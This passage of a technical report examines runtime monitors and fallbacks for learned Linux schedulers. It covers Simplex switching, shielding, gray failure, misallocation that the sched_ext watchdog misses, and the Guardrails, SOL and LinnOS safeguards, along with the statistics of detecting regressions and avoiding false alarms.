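They also ran four other scenarios, again without a collision:

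| Scenario | Untrusted controller in use, cautious rule | Untrusted controller in use, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another at a set distance | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft in formation | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The learned rule was too cautious in two of the scenarios, so learning does not reliably remove needless switches. Neither rule had a safety guarantee in the aircraft test. The cautious rule checked for upcoming collisions rather than for unrecoverable states, which were too hard to calculate. Miller and colleagues prove that the best learned rule is safe if the penalty is large enough, but training may not find that rule. Even 100 flights without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. In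 separate car-following tests, a rule based on simulating the near future broke the safety limit in two of three variations.

Some needless switches happen because nobody has yet proved that a state is recoverable. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these by continuing the analysis while the system runs. In their example with the number between −3 and 8, the initial proof covers only values from −1 to 2. When the untrusted controller tries to go from 2 to 4, the monitor checks whether the trusted controller could recover from there, finds that it could, and adds the new states to the recoverable set. The check fails at 6 because the trusted controller would let the number keep rising. The method then repairs the trusted controller so that it turns the number downwards. This improved default eventually extends the recoverable set to 8, giving the untrusted controller more freedom.

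The harm from a needless switch also depends on how the untrusted controller regains control. Returning control immediately could make the system switch back and forth. Nesti and colleagues use an instability score that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. The trusted controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the score falls below 0.1. Training wheels work similarly, in that the fallback starts at 100 requests and stops when the queues are empty.

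Some switches to a fallback cannot be undone. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone whose fallback was to turn off its motors and open a parachute, so a false alarm ended the flight. Without protection, wind carried the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights. A learned switching rule that used speed and wind balanced escapes against false alarms better than one that used only the distance to the boundary. Eviction in sched_ext resembles the parachute case, because the kernel does not bring the policy back when conditions improve.

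### Blocking single actions

A monitor can also leave the untrusted controller in charge and stop only its unsafe actions, which is called shielding. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one after the controller has chosen it.

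Shielding can permit more actions than Simplex because it does not depend on one particular trusted controller. It accepts an action if *some* sequence of later actions would keep the system safe. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the untrusted controller alternates between two safe states forever, but the trusted controller would crash if it took over in one of them. A Simplex monitor would never let the untrusted controller start, whereas a shield could let it start and block the trusted controller's action in that state.

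This freedom requires a model of how the system responds to each action. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a complete shield has to cover every action in every reachable state, which becomes impractical for large systems. A shield can instead analyse only the next few steps while the system runs, but there is no limit on how long that analysis takes, so this method suits systems that can pause, which a scheduler cannot. Another alternative blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, but it gives a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

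Shielding also does less to improve the policy. Mao and colleagues note that a conventional shield restricts the learner's actions without changing its objective, whereas their penalty trains the learner to avoid needing the fallback.

Linux already does something similar to post-shielding when it replaces a sched_ext policy's suggestion of a forbidden processor with a permitted one. This works because the kernel can detect the error from that one suggestion. It is much harder to stop a policy from crowding all of a web service's threads onto one processor, because each placement is legal and might be sensible on its own. A shield against this would have to track how busy each processor is and predict the backlog that the next placement would cause.

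## What do these designs miss when a policy allocates badly without stalling?

The sched_ext watchdog checks whether each ready task runs within a time limit, not how much processor time it gets. A policy can therefore give a task very little processor time without being evicted.

Suppose eight tasks on one processor always have work to do, and a learned policy lets one of them run for 5 milliseconds after every 25-second wait. The watchdog stops measuring a wait when the task runs, so it never measures more than 25 seconds and never reaches its default limit of 30 seconds. The task gets 5 milliseconds of every 25.005 seconds, or about 0.02 per cent of the processor, while an equal share would be 12.5 per cent. A job that needs one second of processor time would finish in 8 seconds with an equal share, but under this policy it needs 200 turns and takes about 83 minutes.

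A shorter limit doesn't solve the problem, because the length of a wait is a poor measure of fairness. If 1,000 busy tasks take turns of 20 milliseconds on one processor, each waits about 20 seconds between turns even though their shares are equal. A 10-second limit would evict that fair policy but not an unfair one that runs a task only briefly every 9 seconds.

### Forms of misallocation

A wrong weight or a faulty count of the time each task has received can make scheduling persistently unfair to one task. The neglected program makes very slow progress while the machine looks busy and everything else runs normally.

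A policy can also slow programs down by leaving processors idle while tasks wait. The usual rule against this is work conservation, which requires that no processor be idle while another is overloaded (Lawall, Chhaya-Shailesh and colleagues, 2022). A policy breaks the rule if idle processors check only some of the queues for work, or if it keeps sending waking tasks to busy processors.

Poor placement is harder to see because all the processors are busy and the shares may be equal, even though each second of processor time produces less work. A task runs fastest on a processor whose caches, the small fast memories next to it, already hold the task's data. Sliwko (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Schedulers*, cites access times of 3 to 4 processor cycles for the nearest cache and 40 to 100 for the most distant, and main memory is slower still. The figures date from 2007, but the pattern still holds.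 A policy that keeps moving a task between processors makes it fetch its data repeatedly.

Sometimes only a few requests are delayed, for example because they arrive behind a task with a long time slice. If 10 requests in every 1,000 wait an extra 500 milliseconds, the average wait rises by only 5 milliseconds, even though users see occasional long pauses or timeouts.

Finally, a policy can cause problems in another part of the system or for another customer on the same machine. Spreading tasks over more processors may shorten their waits but raise the energy bill by waking processors that were saving power. Running several memory-intensive tasks at once may slow another customer's program that needs the same memory bandwidth. The policy's own score may even improve in these cases, as it can when a generated scheduler starves background work.

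### Idle processors in Linux's own scheduler

The best-known study of misallocation is of a hand-written scheduler. In *The Linux Scheduler*, Lozi, Lepers and colleagues (2016) found four bugs in CFS, then the Linux default, that left processors idle while threads waited. They used a 64-processor AMD machine with eight nodes, each with eight processors and its own memory.

CFS kept a separate queue for each processor so that it could choose the next thread quickly, and it periodically moved threads from busy queues to quieter ones. To save time, it compared groups of processors before individual ones. Three of the bugs were in this balancing, and the other was in how CFS chose a processor for a waking thread.

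| Bug | Cause | Largest measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group imbalance | Comparing average loads hid idle processors | 13 times slower |
| Scheduling group construction | Two distant nodes appeared in both of the groups being compared, so the groups always looked balanced | 27 times slower |
| Overload on wakeup | A waking thread stayed on the same node as the thread that woke it, even if only other nodes had idle processors | 22 per cent |
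| Missing scheduling domains | Developers had accidentally dropped a function call, so balancing between nodes ended after someone switched a processor off and on | 138 times slower |

The group imbalance bug shows how a sensible rule can go wrong. The machine was running a 64-thread compilation and two single-threaded statistics programs. CFS divided each thread's load by the number of threads in its group to stop programs with many threads from taking over. A compilation thread therefore counted for 1/64 as much as a statistics thread.

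In a simplified version, node A has one statistics thread and seven idle processors, so its average load is 1/8, or 0.125. On node B, every processor has two compilation threads, so the average is 2/64, or about 0.031. Node A therefore looks busier than node B, so its idle processors take no work. Lozi and colleagues changed the rule to compare each node's least loaded processor. That gives 0 for node A and 0.031 for node B, so threads move to node A. With this change, the compilation took 13 per cent less time, and the statistics programs ran as fast as before.

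The largest losses came from one scientific program, `lu`, whose threads often wait for each other. The missing-domains bug confined its 64 threads to the eight processors of one node, and the program took 2,196 seconds instead of 16. Having an eighth of the processors explains only a factor of eight. Most of the rest came from threads that used up their turns repeatedly checking for a lock whose holder was not running. On more typical workloads, the bugs reduced performance by 13 to 24 per cent.

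A stall detector would not have caught the problem, because with eight threads to a processor, each would run again well within a second. The researchers first became suspicious when a database ran slowly for no apparent reason, but ordinary monitoring tools missed the idle periods, which lasted only a few hundred milliseconds and moved from one processor to another.

They therefore wrote a checker that looks once a second for an idle processor that could take a thread from an overloaded one. Brief idleness is normal, so the checker monitors the system for another 100 milliseconds and records a fault only if the scheduler has not corrected the problem. The checker used less than 0.5 per cent of processor time with up to 10,000 threads. A second tool plotted every change in the length of each queue, which helped them trace the causes of the faults.

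### Gray failure

Operators of large computer systems call this kind of problem gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a situation in which at least one application detects that the system is unhealthy but the system's own failure detector classifies it as healthy. Recovery depends on the detector, so it doesn't start.

For a sched_ext policy, the detector is the watchdog and the recovery is eviction. This gives four combinations:

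| | All waits within the limit | A wait exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications run well** | No failure | A background task has stalled, but no user has noticed |
| **An application suffers** | Gray failure | An ordinary stall, which leads to eviction |

The earlier example of a web service confined to processor 0 belongs in the lower left because its requests pile up even though none of its threads waits long.

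Huang and colleagues describe a similar incident in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A fault such as a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network, but the manager still received their regular "alive" signals through a working local connection, so it took no action until users reported the problem. A sched_ext task that runs for 5 milliseconds every 25 seconds gives a similarly misleading sign of health.

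One bad component can also affect a large share of requests even when it is a small part of the system. If a request is split into m parts and each part goes to one of n components at random, the chance that at least one part reaches a particular component is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. Huang and colleagues apply this formula to network switches, but it also works for processors. If a policy makes one of eight processors slow and each request has 20 parts, about 93 per cent of requests will include a part that runs on the slow processor.

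They add that gray failures often get worse until the system breaks down completely and the detector finally reacts. On the web server, the backlog could grow until the service ran out of memory and crashed. Even then, the sched_ext watchdog might not react, since a crashed program has no ready tasks.

The paper attributes most cloud incidents to gray failure, based on the engineers' experience at Azure, but gives no counts. It focuses on large distributed systems and notes that single machines can fail in the same way.

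### When unfairness is the aim

A fairness rule in the kernel would detect the neglected task, but it would also reject schedules that a machine's owner wants. *Unfair by design* (Bilodeau-Savaria and Scherzinger, 2026) presents UFS, a hand-written sched_ext policy for databases that handle short customer transactions and long analytical jobs on the same processors.

UFS puts tasks in two tiers, time-sensitive and background. When a time-sensitive task wakes, UFS immediately chooses a processor for it and interrupts any background task running there. Background tasks wait in separate queues, and a processor takes one only when it has no time-sensitive work. Within each tier, groups of tasks share processor time in proportion to their weights.

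In the tests, the PostgreSQL database ran on eight processors under Linux 6.17. Eight database processes handled short transactions, while eight others repeated a long analytical query. In one test the analytical work had the lowest priority, and in another both had equal priority. The table gives response times for the short transactions in milliseconds. Round robin is a Linux real-time policy in which tasks of equal priority take turns of fixed length.

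| Analytical work | Scheduler | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | EEVDF | 3.06 | 5.80 |
| Lowest priority | EEVDF | 6.63 | 14.23 |
| Lowest priority | Round robin | 3.36 | 9.66 |
| Lowest priority | UFS | 3.36 | 6.37 |
| Equal priority | EEVDF | 7.53 | 17.19 |
| Equal priority | Round robin | 183.24 | 1,397.97 |
| Equal priority | UFS | 4.43 | 11.42 |

When the analytical work had the lowest priority, UFS kept response times close to those of a machine with no analytical work. It also completed about twice as many transactions as EEVDF. Round robin had the same mean response time as UFS, but its 95th percentile was 1.5 times as high, a difference that averages alone would not show.

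UFS achieved these gains at the expense of the analytical jobs, whose throughput was lower. It is the best scheduler in the test if the owner regards those jobs as background work, but the same schedule would be a serious misallocation if they belonged to another customer who had paid for an equal share. The kernel can't distinguish these cases using the schedule alone. UFS's strict priority could even cause a stall, because background tasks would not run at all if time-sensitive work kept every processor busy for longer than the watchdog's limit.

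The right share for a task can also change from one moment to the next. A background task may hold a lock that a time-sensitive task needs. If other time-sensitive work keeps the background task off the processor, it cannot release the lock, and the task that needs the lock must wait too, a problem called priority inversion. PostgreSQL therefore reports to UFS which tasks hold or are waiting for a lock, and UFS temporarily raises the priority of a background task that is blocking a time-sensitive one.

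To test this, Bilodeau-Savaria and Scherzinger ran three tasks on one processor: a background task holding a lock, a time-sensitive task waiting for it, and another time-sensitive task that computed continuously. The waiting task got the lock after 7 seconds under UFS and 71 seconds under round robin. Under EEVDF it never got the lock, because PostgreSQL stopped waiting and restarted. They made the test deliberately extreme, and could not produce a lasting priority inversion with their normal database workload.

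Even the rule against idle processors has exceptions. An owner may want some processors to stay asleep to save power, and it can be better for a task to wait briefly for a processor that already holds its data than to start immediately on another. Lozi and colleagues applied their fix for the wakeup bug only on machines set never to let processors sleep. In a note published with the patches, Lozi, Lepers and colleagues warn that the patches may waste energy or reduce performance on other people's machines.

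To detect misallocation, a monitor therefore needs the owner to specify what they want. The watchdog can work without this specification because hardly anyone wants a ready task to wait indefinitely.

### Finding out who ran during a wait

An operator who knows that a program is waiting too long still has to find out why. Linux reports how long tasks wait, but not which other tasks were running at the time. In *SchedBlame*, Li, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a tool they built at the ride-hailing company DiDi that supplies the missing information for containers, the isolated groups of programs that share a cloud machine.

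For each processor, SchedBlame keeps a list of the monitored containers with a thread waiting there. When the processor switches tasks, the tool records which container just ran, for how long, and which others were waiting. For each waiting container, it counts that running time as delay caused by the container that ran. If container A waits 40 milliseconds while B runs for 30 and C for 10, SchedBlame attributes 30 milliseconds of A's delay to B and 10 to C.

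Every second, the tool adds up four quantities for each monitored container:

- R, the time it ran.
- I, the time it waited while another of its own threads ran.
- E, the time it waited while other containers ran.
- T, the time it could not run because it had used up its own quota.

It then calculates E / (R + I + E + T), the fraction of the processor time a container needed that went to others. If container A also ran for 10 milliseconds, the result is 40/50, or 80 per cent.

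This method finds delays that simpler methods miss. Some tools count how often one container interrupts another, but they miss a container that starves without being interrupted because the scheduler never picks it. Others look for containers whose activity rises when the victim slows down, which becomes unreliable when several containers are delayed at once.

On a 96-processor production machine with 84 monitored containers, the tool reduced the throughput of a Redis database by about 1 per cent and used 6 per cent of one processor, without a noticeable change in p99 latency. Li and colleagues have not yet measured how accurately it attributes delays or how reliably it detects problems, but they list its known errors. For example, if a container sits inside a larger group that has used up its quota, the tool may wrongly attribute the delay to neighbours.

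SchedBlame would give misleading results for both examples of bad policies in this report. If the eight tasks on one processor were in separate containers, the neglected one would wait 25 seconds while the other seven ran for about 3.6 seconds each. SchedBlame would blame all seven, although they had done nothing unusual and the fault lay with the policy that chose them. The threads of the web service confined to processor 0 wait only for each other, so SchedBlame would report that the service was overloading itself.

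SchedBlame could also stop raising alarms. By default, it reports a container only when the fraction of time lost to others exceeds the 99th percentile of its last 600 readings. The neglected task loses nearly 100 per cent of its time to others in almost every second, so within about ten seconds that percentile would reach 100 per cent, which no later reading could exceed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say they would fix it first.

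SchedBlame runs on Linux 4.18 and 5.10, both older than sched_ext, and relies on CFS counters. Li and colleagues note that a BPF scheduler could change what those counters mean. SchedBlame also covers only time spent waiting for a processor, so it cannot attribute a slowdown caused by shared caches or memory bandwidth.

### Ordinary schedulers misallocate too

These examples support the objection that misallocation is a poor reason to distrust learned schedulers if Linux's own scheduler also wastes processors. The evidence that it does is strong. The bugs in CFS persisted through several kernel versions, and one survived a rewrite of the load calculation it depended on.

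EEVDF, the current default, also places tasks badly in some conditions. In the database tests, it gave the short transactions up to 10,000 times the weight of the analytical work, but their throughput halved. When a short task woke and its usual processor was busy, EEVDF looked for an idle one nearby. Short tasks pause frequently, so the processors already running them fell idle most often, and more short tasks piled up there while analytical work kept the other processors. EEVDF's periodic balancing corrected this too slowly to help such brief tasks.

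The usual reply is that learned policies may fail in less familiar ways. Saxena and colleagues give examples that make this concern credible, though none involves a processor scheduler. One learned controller for network traffic could suddenly stop using most of the available bandwidth and fail to recover. A learned system for placing data on storage devices performed poorly under heavy random writes. A kernel update can also change the system enough to make a model's training data outdated.

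The hand-written scheduler's failures were also hard to recognize, and Lozi and colleagues had to build special tools to find them. But once they had, they could read the code, find the missing function call and put it back, and anyone running the same kernel could use the fix. A neural network can't be repaired this way because it has no such line of code to restore. This is less of a problem for a scheduler written by a language model, since its code is readable, but if each machine runs its own generated policy, a fix for one may not help the others.

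None of these studies compares how often learned and hand-written schedulers misallocate on the same workloads, so they cannot show which is worse overall. But they support judging a learned policy against the default scheduler on the same machine rather than against perfect allocation.

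## Can monitors of performance and fairness catch bad allocation?

Once a machine's owner has defined good allocation, a monitor can check for it while the system runs. Saxena and colleagues, who collected practitioners' objections to learned policies, also proposed Guardrails, a general way to build such monitors into a kernel. Each guardrail specifies a property the running system should have and an action for the kernel to take if the property fails. A developer would write both in a few lines, and a compiler would turn them into a monitor that runs in the kernel as either a BPF program or an ordinary kernel module.

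### What a guardrail can check

The properties concern a model's inputs, its outputs, or the behaviour of the whole system. The table shows how they apply to scheduling and to the earlier example of a policy confining all 16 threads of a web service to processor 0.

| Property | Example for a scheduler | Would it catch the confined web service? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The number of ready tasks is within the range seen in training | Only if the workload is also unusual |
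| Similar inputs give similar outputs | A tiny change in a task's measured run time does not move it to another processor | No |
| Outputs are legal | The chosen processor exists | No |
| Decisions are good enough | Requests are no slower than under the default scheduler | Yes |
| The model saves more time than it uses | Inference takes less time than better placement saves | Yes, if the monitor measures the saving, because this placement loses time |
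| The system stays fair and live | No ready task waits more than 100 ms, and waits are similar across tasks | Not with the 100 ms limit, but possibly by comparing waits |

A policy can allocate badly even when its inputs are familiar and its outputs are legal, so a monitor can check for misallocation directly only through properties of the system's behaviour. These properties are also the hardest to specify. Saxena and colleagues expect to derive some of them from the reward used in training, but a reasonable bound on unfairness depends on the machine and what it is for. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them automatically as the system runs, though a bound tightened during a quiet week may be too strict when load rises.

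### Triggers, rules and actions

Each property has a rule, which is the condition the kernel checks, and a trigger, which determines when the kernel checks it. A trigger can be a timer or a call to a particular kernel function. Because the two are separate, a developer can have the same rule checked every second or every ten seconds, depending on how much overhead is acceptable.

Many rules need data from several parts of the kernel. A limit on the average time to handle a page fault, for example, has to cover every place in the kernel that can cause one. Guardrails therefore includes a shared store where kernel code saves values by name and monitors look them up.

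A guardrail for the hypothetical web server might look like this:

```
guardrail web-latency {
  trigger: { TIMER(start_time, 1e9) },      // every second
  rule:    { LOAD(web_p99_ms) <= 20 },
  action:  { REPLACE(learned_policy, default_policy) }
}
```

The requests wait in the web service's own queue, so the service would have to supply `web_p99_ms` itself.

Saxena and colleagues define four actions:

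- `REPORT` logs the violation and its circumstances for someone to study later.
- `REPLACE` swaps the learned policy for a known safe one.
- `RETRAIN` starts training the model again on newer data. This happens offline, so it cannot help with the current problem.
- `DEPRIORITIZE` lowers the priority of other tasks or kills them to free resources.

The right action depends on the cause. On the web server, `REPORT` would leave the backlog growing by 500 requests a second. `DEPRIORITIZE` would be no better, because killing the batch job would free seven processors but the policy would still keep the web threads on processor 0. Only `REPLACE` would end the misallocation promptly.

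### The LinnOS example

Saxena and colleagues tested only one guardrail, and it supervises storage reads rather than processor scheduling. It monitors LinnOS, a modified Linux that predicts whether a read from a solid-state drive will be slow. Such drives sometimes delay reads while they do internal housekeeping. Hao, Toksoz and colleagues (2020), in *LinnOS*, trained a small neural network to predict these delays from the number of accesses now waiting, how long the last four took, and how many were waiting when each of those four arrived. If the network predicts a slow read, LinnOS refuses it immediately, and the application reads a copy of the data from another drive.

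If the network wrongly predicts "slow", the application goes to another drive unnecessarily, which can add as little as a few microseconds. A wrong "fast" prediction leaves the read stuck in a busy drive, and LinnOS cannot take it back. Hao and colleagues trained the network to avoid this second error, which they call a false submit, even if that meant more wrong "slow" predictions.

The guardrail checks every second whether false submits exceed 5 per cent. If they do, it sets a variable that turns the model off, and reads go to the drive as they would in ordinary Linux. Saxena and colleagues plot the moving average of access times for LinnOS with and without the guardrail. The guardrail trips about midway through the plot, and from then on the average is lower with it than without it.

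This shows that the mechanism can work, but it provides very little evidence of how well it works in general. Saxena and colleagues do not describe the workload, the drive or the number of runs, and they call the experiments preliminary in their talk slides. They chose a failure they already understood and a measurement that reveals it. They also plot average times, which can hide the occasional long delays that Hao and colleagues built LinnOS mainly to remove.

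The comparison also leaves out hedging, another remedy, which sends a duplicate read to a different drive if the first takes too long. Hao and colleagues already used it when the false-submit rate exceeded 5 per cent, a level they treated as significant. At a rate of 6 per cent, for instance, LinnOS sends the duplicate once a read has taken longer than 94 per cent of reads normally do. Saxena and colleagues do not say whether hedging was on in their test, so readers cannot tell from the plot whether turning the model off is better than keeping it and hedging.

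The property covers only one of the model's errors, the false submit. A broken model that predicted "slow" for every read would never cause a false submit on the drives it rejected, so the guardrail would leave it running. Applications would try one drive after another until they reached the last copy, which LinnOS reads without a prediction.

### Later work on Guardrails

No fuller implementation or evaluation of Guardrails appears to be public. A later ACM SIGOPS article by the team behind it, the Learning-Directed Operating System (LDOS) project, still describes monitors of this kind as something the project needs, and cites only the 2025 proposal. The four recent publications on the LDOS home page, dated September and December 2026, are about other subjects, although such a short list is weak evidence. Even the compiler is still mostly a plan, since the slides list compilation into the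 kernel, low-overhead measurement and interference between guardrails as open problems.

Related systems provide some of the missing parts. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that Linux has had a runtime-verification subsystem since version 6.0. The subsystem checks kernel events against a hand-drawn model of permitted sequences and responds to a violation by logging a message or halting the machine, neither of which replaces a bad policy. The paper's system, BPFence, compiles written security rules into BPF monitors, which suggests that the compilation step is feasible, at least for rules about sequences of events.

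*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) presents ReGuard, a system that searches for conditions in which a learned network controller does much worse than a reference policy. From these comparisons, ReGuard derives simple rules for when to trust the controller and when to apply a limited correction. It therefore does not have to run the reference policy alongside the controller or switch the controller off entirely, but its rules depend on the search having found the conditions in which the controller does badly.

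### SOL's separate safeguards

There is much better evidence for an earlier Microsoft system. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for agents, small management programs that run on each cloud server beside customers' virtual machines. Microsoft's Azure cloud had 77 such agents, and the researchers judged that 35 per cent of them could benefit from learning.

SOL splits a learning agent into a model, which makes predictions, and an actuator, which acts on them. They run in separate threads so that a slow model cannot hold up the actuator. The developer has to write safeguards for each stage:

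1. A data check rejects bad measurements before the model learns from them.
2. A model check regularly tests the model's accuracy. While the model fails this check, SOL passes the actuator a cautious default prediction instead.
3. An expiry time on every prediction, with a limit on how long the actuator waits for a new one, prevents the agent from acting on old information.
4. An action check measures the effect on customers or the machine, whatever the model's accuracy. If it fails, the agent undoes or limits its intervention.

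An operator can also call a clean-up function at any time, even if the agent has crashed, to stop the agent and restore the server.

The researchers built three agents. SmartOverclock raises processor speed when a workload would benefit. SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle processor cores to another virtual machine and tries to return them before the customer needs them. SmartMemory moves less-used data to slower memory, aiming to keep at least 80 per cent of accesses in the faster memory.

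| Agent | Fault or difficult condition | Without the relevant safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of processor readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the highest speed for a disk-bound program | Power use rises 268% | Rises 18% |
| SmartOverclock | Predictions stop for 30 seconds as the workload becomes idle | Power use rises 36% | Rises 3% |
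| SmartHarvest | Model learns from misleading periods of full use | Customer's p99 latency rises up to 40% | Rises less than 10% |
| SmartMemory | Workload alternates between 150 seconds of activity and 80 of sleep | Meets its target 66% of the time | 90% |

SmartHarvest is the closest to a scheduler. Its action check measures how long the customer's virtual processors wait for physical ones, and returns all borrowed cores if the 99th percentile of these waits is too high. A similar check could catch a policy that leaves a service with too few processors, if someone had set a suitable limit.

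The SmartMemory test shows why SOL checks the model as well as its effects. About 800 seconds in, the model became inaccurate for a long period. With only the action check, the agent took several minutes to get back within its target. When SOL also checked the model, the agent stopped using the bad predictions and stayed within its target. Wang and colleagues call the action check a lagging indicator because it reacts only after the harm has begun. A generated scheduling program may contain no model and make no explicit predictions, which would leave only lagging indicators to check.

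These results are good evidence that safeguards can limit known failures, but they come from a single server, and the researchers injected faults of the kinds the safeguards were designed for. The tests also measure the losses avoided during failures, not how often the safeguards interfere with a healthy agent. Saxena and colleagues mainly criticize SOL for tying its checks to individual agents, which makes it hard to express a property such as fairness that several agents affect together. Guardrails is more general in this respect, but its developers have tested it far less.

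### How many requests it takes to notice

A performance monitor also faces a statistical limit. Suppose that 1 per cent of a service's requests were slower than some threshold under the old policy, so the threshold is the old p99 latency. Under a new policy, 1.2 per cent are slower. To detect the difference, an operator can compare a group of requests under each policy. The number needed in each group is approximately

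n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.012. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 43,000 requests in each group. Even then, the test would miss one in five regressions of this size.

| Share of requests slower than the old p99 | Requests needed in each group | Time at 1,000 a second in each group | Time at ten an hour in each group |
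|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 1.2% | 43,000 | 43 seconds | 6 months |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 8 seconds | 1 month |
| 2% | 2,300 | 2.3 seconds | 10 days |

Severe misallocations are therefore easy to detect on a busy service. When the web service is confined to processor 0, nearly every request soon becomes slow, and a few dozen requests would be enough to detect the problem. A small regression in a rarely used program could go unnoticed for months.

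The number of people affected before detection may be similar for busy and rarely used programs. In the 1.2 per cent case, the new policy causes about 85 additional slow requests before detection, whether that takes 43 seconds or six months. But each request to a rarely used program can matter more. A program that receives ten requests an hour might produce large financial reports, each with a deadline.

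The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but requests that arrive together often share the same conditions. If they come in groups of 100 and the correlation within a group is 0.05, the operator needs about six times as many requests (1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95), or roughly 250,000 instead of 43,000.

### Why there has to be a comparison group

In their slides, Saxena and colleagues suggest a rule that compares the learned policy's performance with the default scheduler's every ten seconds. This is the right standard, but a machine cannot run the same tasks under both schedulers at once, so the monitor needs another source for the default's performance.

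Comparing current performance with past measurements is risky because load changes. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals and service times, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second takes 5 milliseconds on average to answer a request when 800 arrive each second, and 10 milliseconds when 900 arrive. A monitor that compared today's latency with yesterday's would flag the policy for a doubling caused entirely by traffic. It could also miss a bad policy when traffic is light.

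Canary deployment solves much of this problem. The operator runs the new version on a small share of machines and the old one on the rest, with both groups handling similar traffic at the same time. A rise in traffic affects both groups, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes automated canary analysis as a statistical decision about whether the new version behaves worse than the old one. Canary deployment also limits the damage from a bad version, since most users never encounter it.

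This protection makes detection slower. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second. If half go to each policy, collecting 43,000 for each takes about 86 seconds. If only 5 per cent go to the new policy, the much larger control group reduces the number needed from the new policy to about 24,000, but these arrive at only 50 a second, so collecting them takes about eight minutes.

A fair comparison also needs several machines in each group, chosen at random. If the only machine running the new policy has a failing fan, even a million requests won't separate the fan's effect from the policy's. The trial also has to last long enough to include rare events. A one-hour canary cannot test how a policy handles a monthly payroll run. Because the canary compares two versions, it cannot reveal a fault they share, such as the way Linux's own scheduler left processors idle for years.

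An owner with only one server can alternate between policies in random order instead, but each policy then starts with the backlog left by the other. In the earlier queue example, the default scheduler took 125 seconds to clear the backlog from a 30-second failure. If the owner switched policies every minute, that delay would often be counted against the default. The owner would need to use longer periods and discard the data from the first few minutes of each.

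### How rare false alarms have to be

A monitor that runs every second checks the policy 86,400 times a day. If 0.1 per cent of those checks raise a false alarm, the monitor evicts a healthy policy about 86 times a day, or once every 17 minutes, assuming the policy reloads immediately. If the policy instead stays off for five minutes after each eviction, the machine unnecessarily spends about 23 per cent of its time on the default scheduler. With immediate reloading, if the policy really fails once a month, there are about 2,600 false alarms for every true one.

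The LinnOS guardrail shows how easily false alarms can arise. Suppose the model's underlying false-submit rate is 4 per cent, below the limit of 5 per cent, and the monitor calculates the rate separately for each second. The measured rate will still exceed the limit in some seconds by chance.

| Reads submitted each second | Checks that exceed 5% by chance | Average time to the first false alarm |
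|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | Fewer than one in a million | About a month |

If errors are independent, the same rule is useless on a quiet drive but quite reliable on a busy one. A sensible guardrail would wait for a minimum number of reads instead of a fixed time.

Requiring several failed checks in a row also reduces false alarms. If checks were independent and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, two in a row would occur about once every 12 days, and three in a row about once every 32 years. In practice, checks are rarely independent. A ten-second burst of traffic can make ten checks fail together, and requiring three failures in a row would not prevent that false alarm.

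SOL smooths its measurements over longer periods. Each second, SmartOverclock estimates how much a workload could gain from a higher speed. It stops overclocking only if the 90th percentile of these estimates over the last 100 seconds is too low, so overclocking continues through a brief lull and stops after about 90 seconds of low estimates. After about ten seconds of renewed activity, the percentile rises and overclocking can resume. Stopping slowly and resuming quickly is reasonable when the main danger is wasted electricity, but on the confined web server, waiting 90 seconds would leave a backlog of 45,000 requests.

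### Oscillation between policy and fallback

If a guardrail turns a policy back on automatically, the system may switch back and forth, especially if turning the policy off changes the measurement. Turning off LinnOS's model ends its "fast" predictions, so no new false submits can occur. If the monitor then measured a false-submit rate of zero and turned the model back on, a bad model would run every other second. The published example avoids this by having no rule for turning the model back on.

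SOL has a better solution for predictive models. While a model fails its accuracy check, it continues to learn and make predictions, but SOL keeps the actuator from using them until the model passes again. The same approach could work for LinnOS, because ordinary Linux would submit every read, and the time each one took could be measured. It works less well for a scheduler. If the learned policy would have moved a task to processor 3 but the default left it on processor 5, nobody can observe how the task would have run on processor 3.

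Guardrails can also conflict. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between them indefinitely. On the hypothetical server, the web service needs two processors, which leaves six for the batch job. Suppose one guardrail limits web latency and another requires the batch job to get at least 6.5 processors. When the batch guardrail intervenes, the web service has only 1.5 processors, enough for 750 of its 1,000 requests a second. The backlog grows until the latency guardrail intervenes, and batch throughput falls below its limit again. No scheduler can satisfy both rules, so the rules need to be corrected.

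To limit oscillation between a policy and its fallback, control engineers use separate thresholds for leaving the policy and returning to it, as in the pendulum and load-balancing experiments. An operator can also lengthen the wait before retrying the policy after each failure. If the first wait is one minute and each later wait is twice as long, a policy that always fails immediately gets only 11 trials in its first day. But false alarms lengthen the wait for a good policy in the same way.

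### Provoking a fallback on purpose

An application may be able to trigger a guardrail deliberately. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could abuse retraining by triggering it repeatedly. The same reasoning applies to fallback, although nobody appears to have tested such an attack on a scheduler.

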